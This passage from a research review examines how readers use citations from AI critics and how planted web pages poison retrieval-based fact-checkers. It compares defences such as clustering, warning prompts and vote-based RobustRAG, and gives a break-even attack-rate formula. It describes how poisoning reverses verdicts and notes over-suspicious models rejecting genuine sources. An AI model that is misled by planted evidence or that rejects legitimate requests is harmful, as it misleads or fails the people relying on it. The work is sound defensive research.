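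Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no clear evidence that an AI's explanations made people rely more on its wrong verdicts. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a confidence level and two evidence documents. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when the AI explained its verdict, 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty and 35.5% when it gave no explanation. The differences were not statistically significant.

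This does not contradict the DeepMind result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict and could read the evidence, so the study measured the effect of adding an explanation to both. Jain and colleagues compared their assisted raters with people who had seen no verdict. The explanations in the newer study also referred to particular passages, which readers could check. One participant said that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic".

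Readers also need computed results in a form they can understand. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, studied claims about visits to a website, such as the share of users who abandon a purchase. Chatbots often offer the program code behind such a number. The researchers instead let readers hover over the number to see each step in plain language, including which visitors the calculation covered and how many reached each stage.

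Law and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, all the claims were correct, and people who could see the steps rated them as more accurate than people who saw no explanation did. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people who could see the steps rated those as less accurate than people who saw code or nothing did. The experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not what they would do about them. But the results suggest that a verification tool can help readers judge a claim if non-programmers can follow its work.

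### Whether readers open the sources

Showing evidence cannot help people who don't look at it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Checking was easy because the documents were on the same page as the verdict, and participants had a reason to check because their task was to decide whether to rely on the AI. Explanations made them check less, reducing the share who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%.

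People open ordinary links much less often. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers came with links, people opened at least one in 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 people never opened any. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot it tested. With ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Both studies tested answers to questions rather than critiques, and people may check more carefully when their job is to find mistakes.

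When the AI was wrong, Kim and colleagues' participants usually answered incorrectly even if they had opened a source. They were correct 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they had not, though the sources were real and mostly accurate. The people who chose to open links may also have differed from the others, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

A critique with many sources takes more work to check. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 responses from four AI search engines and found that those with in-text citations had nine on average. Few readers are likely to check that many, so a critic could help by selecting the two or three most important passages. But then the reader depends on the critic's selection and may never see the evidence against its verdict.

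### Whether citations raise trust in wrong answers

Good sources can reduce trust in wrong answers even though few people open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to answers without explanations lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Adding an explanation instead of links raised agreement with wrong answers to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was 76.9% with both, so the explanation removed most of the benefit of the links.

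Citations can increase trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with no citations, one or five. Some people received relevant citations, and others received random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Random citations still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and one citation raised it as much as five. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though they only had to hover over a number to see the web address.

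In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed AI-generated search results to 4,927 people in the United States. References with broken or invented links increased trust about as much as references with valid ones, so readers did not seem to distinguish good references from bad. The effect of adding references varied by subject. It was significant for the questions on inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six.

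Both experiments measured trust in answers rather than belief in false claims, and an answer with a bad citation can still be true. Still, they show that people may treat a citation as a sign of quality without checking it. That is risky because how often a model cites sources can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% of its answers and was right 93.7% of the time. The paper found no significant link between citing sources and being right across the six models it tested, but six models are too few to rule one out.

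A page planted by an attacker is harder to spot than a broken link, because it exists and supports the claim. A critic that believes the page may quote it to the reader as evidence. Checking the quote against the page would not reveal the problem, since the page does contain the false statement. Hiding the critic's verdict would not solve this either, because the reader would still see the attacker's text.

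None of these experiments tested readers with pages planted by an attacker. Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable and removed the names of the sources. Some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible, and an attacker can easily invent statistics. The researchers also warn that evidence taken out of context could be very persuasive. Jain and colleagues' raters could do their own research as well as read the critic's quotes. This gives some protection, but less if their searches return the same planted pages.

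## Which defences work, and how common attacks must be before tools do net harm

Developers also try to stop planted pages from changing a critic's verdict. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts these defences by when they act: during retrieval, during ranking, while the model writes its answer, or afterwards, when someone traces an error to its source. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on systems that answer questions or recommend products, and rarely on critics.

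### Filtering what the search returns

He et al. tested defences against their own attack on the fact-checkers DEFAME and InFact, with planted texts making up 1% of each store. One defence, clustering, splits each search's results into two groups by similarity and treats the group whose texts are more alike as suspect, because texts written for the same purpose tend to resemble each other. Another defence rewords the claim before checking it, so that it no longer matches the wording the attacker prepared for.

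| Fact-checker | Defence | Verdicts reversed | Any wrong verdict | Planted share of retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | None | 42.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| DEFAME | Rewording | 39.4% | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| DEFAME | Clustering | 26.0% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| InFact | None | 46.0% | 65.3% | 25.4% |
| InFact | Rewording | 39.4% | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| InFact | Clustering | 26.6% | 47.5% | 21.4% |

Clustering prevented about 40% of the reversals. It helped DEFAME's overall accuracy less, because the share of verdicts that changed to "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence" rose from 13.4% to 21.2%. Clustering worked much better against the older PoisonedRAG attack, cutting reversals on DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%. Fact2Fiction's texts probably vary more, because they address several smaller questions.

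A third defence removes text that a language model predicts unusually poorly. He et al. found that planted and genuine texts scored too similarly on this measure for the defence to work. They did not adapt their attack to any of these defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. They also did not report how often clustering discards honest evidence when nobody is attacking.

A filter that catches one planted passage can miss five. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested question-answering systems that read the top five passages from a search. Two of their detectors score how well each passage matches the question and flag an unusual spread. With one planted passage per question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA responses that contained the attacker's false answer. With five, neither caught any of the 96, presumably because the planted passages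 then made up most of the top five and no longer stood out.

Defences can also spoil answers that would have been fine. TrustRAG discards suspicious groups of passages, then compares the rest with what the model learned in training. Dahal and Xiong's adapted version cut the number of HotpotQA answers that endorsed the falsehood from 35 to 11 out of 100 when there was one planted passage. But Dahal and Xiong also read 40 answers in which the false answer had appeared or disappeared, and found that TrustRAG had rescued 16 and caused 6 to endorse the falsehood. How much it harms answers to ordinary questions is unclear, because the grading model gave no clear verdict on 147 of 200. TrustRAG would probably also help less with obscure claims, since the model has learned little about them.

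Some filters may score well because of a quirk in the test passages. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, which makes the passages easier to spot. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) rebuilt a filter called RAGuard and deleted only that question from the passages. The share of planted passages that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%, although the search still retrieved 93% of them. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used passages that began with the target question. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the filter blocked honest documents at the setting its developers would use.

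### Telling the model to be suspicious

A developer can instead warn the model about unreliable sources. In SearchGEO, where attackers tried to make search agents recommend a brand, Chen and colleagues added a prompt telling three models to examine and compare their sources. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

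The warning in HAE-GEO, the test with invented brands, also helped some agents much more than others. Bi and colleagues found that when the false claim came with apparent corroboration, the warning reduced Kimi-K3's rate of endorsing the brand from 35.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%.

The warning made agents check brands more often, but this rarely led them to drop a brand they had taken up. In only 23 of the 3,600 runs with the warning did an agent take up an invented brand and then find independent evidence about it, and in 17 it went on to drop the brand. These runs are too few to explain most of the improvement, so the warning may have worked mainly by making agents less likely to consider unfamiliar brands at all.

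The warning also made all ten agents' answers less useful, though the drop was sometimes tiny, and they processed about 25% more text on average. Bi and colleagues also tested letting two models reason at length before answering, which cut endorsements by 9 to 20 percentage points, both with and without the warning.

A warning can also backfire. Dahal and Xiong told Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, the warning increased how often the model endorsed the false answer, from 35% to 61% of questions in HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% in Natural Questions. Developers should therefore test a warning on the model that will receive it.

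A more suspicious model may also reject genuine sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, often denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were real. Chen and colleagues lowered the stakes in four of these scenarios by asking for an add-on that only read information, such as one that summarised flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude stopped denying that the program was real but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. The attack success rate does not measure this problem, because a critic that rejected every claim would never endorse a false one.

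### Checking past decisions before using them

Some systems also retrieve earlier decisions, which can be wrong by accident or because someone altered them. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a task close to criticism. A model reads written rules and three similar past cases with their recorded decisions, then approves or denies requests such as refunds and insurance claims. On borderline requests under nine public policies, changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 42 percentage points.

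The researchers then built a store of 468 past cases under fictional policies and reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions at random. To catch the errors, they tested a checking model that read the facts of each retrieved case without the recorded decision, decided the case again, and passed on its own decision instead.

Without the check, the false records shifted new decisions by 15.7 points towards the errors. Yao and colleagues had aimed to reduce the shift by at least 70%, but four versions of the check reduced it by only 31% to 50%, and each estimate was also consistent with no improvement. The checking models never saw the false decisions, so the remaining shift came from their own mistakes.

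A further analysis, not planned in advance, measured only the effect of the reversed records. Without the check, the records shifted decisions by 18 points when the reversals were random and by 40 points when they were in the search's top-ranked cases. With the check, the shift was at most 10 points. The check therefore seems to have removed most of the harm from false records while adding some errors. Simply hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well against random reversals, with a shift of 3 points, but the shift was 17 points when the reversals were in the top-ranked cases.

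This method worked because the facts in each case were still accurate. A planted web page misstates the facts, so a second model that read only that page could reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Searching only when unsure

A critic that searches less gives outsiders fewer chances to mislead it. In the method that Badshah and colleagues developed, the critic first answers "True" or "False" from memory. Its uncertainty is

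U = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to "True". U is 0 when the model is certain and highest when p is 0.5. If U is no higher than a first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the critic searches the web and judges again. If its uncertainty is now no higher than a second threshold, the new verdict stands, and if not, the critic abstains.

To set the thresholds, the developer chooses the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts that stand, such as 20%. The critic then judges about 1,000 cases with known answers, both with and without search. For each pair of thresholds, a program counts how many verdicts would stand and how many of those are wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for chance in the sample. Finally, it picks the pair that lets the most verdicts stand while keeping that limit at or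 below 20%.

For example, if 800 verdicts would stand and 136 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 17% and its upper limit at 95% confidence is just over 19%, so the pair qualifies. If only 100 would stand and 17 are wrong, the observed rate is the same but the upper limit is above 24%, so the pair fails.

With a 20% limit, Qwen3-8B could give verdicts on 7% of its own Natural Questions answers from memory alone and on 82% when it could also search. With a stricter 5% limit, it abstained on almost everything in three of the four question sets.

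The guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the calibration cases and that the critic's error rate after searching stays about the same. Strictly, it applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also tested a more cautious version that allows for trying many pairs. When they repeated the searches about three months later, fewer than half of the results overlapped with the originals, but the error rate stayed below the limit. That test covered only ordinary changes to the web, and they did not test the method against source poisoning.

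An attacker can break both assumptions by choosing unusual claims and planting evidence after calibration. If several planted pages agree, the critic could become confident in the wrong verdict, and that verdict would then pass the second threshold. Recalibrating on known attacks would help only if later attacks resembled them.

The method keeps planted pages away from claims the critic can settle from memory. With the 20% limit, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of TriviaQA cases this way, but the smaller Qwen3-4B settled only 9%. The critic still searches when checking the claims it knows least about. An attacker might also trigger a search by wording a familiar claim so obscurely that the critic becomes unsure.

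### Judging passages separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence for question-answering systems that limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. One version then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer using only the common keywords.

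A fact-checker could do something similar with votes. Suppose it judges ten passages separately and gets seven votes for "refuted", two for "supported" and one for neither. If a planted passage replaces one of the seven and adds a vote for "supported", the count becomes six to three. A second makes it five to four, and a third reverses the verdict. The original verdict therefore survives two planted passages, whatever they contain, provided each can change only one vote.

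Xiang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that some answers would stay correct even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. In tests that mostly allowed one planted passage among ten, they could prove this for 38% of questions about recent news. The remaining answers might also have survived an attack, but they could not prove it. Without an attack, the defended system's accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for an ordinary system.

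The defence needs more useful honest passages than planted ones. In DEFAME, most of the retrieved texts were planted, so the attacker would often have won a vote. A vote would have been more likely to work in InFact.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine facts. In the example of Acme's founder, one passage names the birthplace and another places it in France, and both are needed to settle the claim.

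Dahal and Xiong's results fit this concern. When one of the five passages was planted, their version of RobustRAG cut endorsements of the false answer on Natural Questions from 42 to 20 out of 100. It did not clearly help on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. On both datasets, with five planted passages, the system endorsed the false answer in more than half of the cases the grading model could decide.

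Newer methods combine the evidence differently. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small samples from the retrieved texts and combines numerical representations of them, so that no single text should dominate. Its standard test plants one text among eight, which is far milder than the attack on DEFAME. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also seeks a provable guarantee, based on agreement among sources, but this offers little protection when one person has published most of the pages.

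RobustRAG's guarantee covers adaptive attackers, but only up to a fixed number of planted passages. Few of the other defences have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. When Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own filter this way, 97.7% of the planted documents got through. The attackers in the tests of clustering, warning prompts and checked records did not adapt to the defence. Combining defences may help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which combinations did better than single methods but still left some risk.

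### The break-even attack rate

Since no defence stops every attack, a developer has to compare the errors a tool prevents with the errors attackers can cause through it. Let A₀ be the critic's accuracy without the tool, A₁ its accuracy with the tool when nobody attacks, and F the system fail rate, the share of correct verdicts that an attack makes wrong. If attackers target a share q of all cases, the critic with the tool is right on a share

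A₁ × (1 − q × F)

of them. Setting this equal to A₀ and solving for q gives the break-even rate:

q = (A₁ − A₀) / (A₁ × F)

Below this rate the tool makes the critic more accurate overall, and above it the critic would do better without the tool.

Search raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on its own Natural Questions answers from 54% to 79%. At DEFAME's fail rate of 55.8%, that gain disappears once attackers target about 57% of cases (0.25 / (0.79 × 0.558)). GPT-4o with a strong prompt gained much less from tools on long factual answers, from 78% to 80%. At the same fail rate, that gain disappears once attackers target about 4.5% of cases.

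These figures come from different systems, so they illustrate the calculation and do not describe any real critic. The formula assumes that attacks never affect a critic that has no tools, that each attack is equally likely to succeed, and that all errors are equally harmful. The table shows how the break-even rate changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Accuracy rises from 54% to 79% | Accuracy rises from 78% to 80% |
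|---|---|---|
| Basic formula, fail rate 55.8% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Clustering cuts the fail rate to 47.2% at no cost | 67% | 5.3% |
| Attacks also spoil 10% of correct verdicts without tools | 65% | 5.4% |
| Attackers target only correct verdicts they can overturn | 25% | 2% |
| An error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one | 5.7% | 0.45% |
| Planted pages reach the critic in only 10% of attacks | The tool always helps | 45% |

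An attacker who can test claims on the critic beforehand can use only the attacks that work. If every attack overturns a correct verdict, the tool stops helping once the share of cases attacked equals the gain in accuracy, which is 25 percentage points in one example and 2 in the other.

The benefit of search can also differ greatly between subjects, which an average doesn't show. On PopQA, which covers many little-known people and works, search raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on its own answers from 44% to 88%. The break-even rate there is about 90% at DEFAME's fail rate, and would still be about 56% if attacks on obscure subjects succeeded 90% of the time. On famous subjects, where the critic gains little from searching, a few attacks could outweigh the benefit. A developer could therefore let the critic search only on some subjects.

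The severity of each kind of error matters just as much. A monitor that wrongly allows an agent to delete a company's data does far more damage than one that wrongly blocks a harmless command. If errors caused by attacks do ten times as much harm as ordinary ones, the break-even rate falls to a tenth. An abstention may do less harm than a false verdict. If it does a fifth as much, the break-even rate in the 78% to 80% example rises from 4.5% to 5.5%, and to 8.3% with clustering, which turned many reversals into abstentions.

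Kumar and Sahaym describe how to apply similar reasoning to single documents. If admitting a planted document does ρ times as much harm as blocking an honest one, a filter should block any document whose chance of being planted is above 1 / (1 + ρ). If ρ is 9, that threshold is 10%. This requires the filter to estimate those chances accurately, and an adaptive attacker will try to make its estimates wrong.

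A defence that lowers accuracy even slightly on ordinary claims can do more harm than good. In the 78% to 80% example, suppose that clustering discards enough genuine evidence to lower accuracy with the tool to 79%. The break-even attack rate then falls to 2.7%, compared with 4.5% without the defence. Developers therefore need evaluations that include a filter's false alarms.

The other missing figure is how often attackers target critics in real use. That rate probably depends on what attackers stand to gain, and it could change quickly. A critic that scores practice answers inside a company may attract no outside attackers, while a public fact-checker may attract many in the week before an election.
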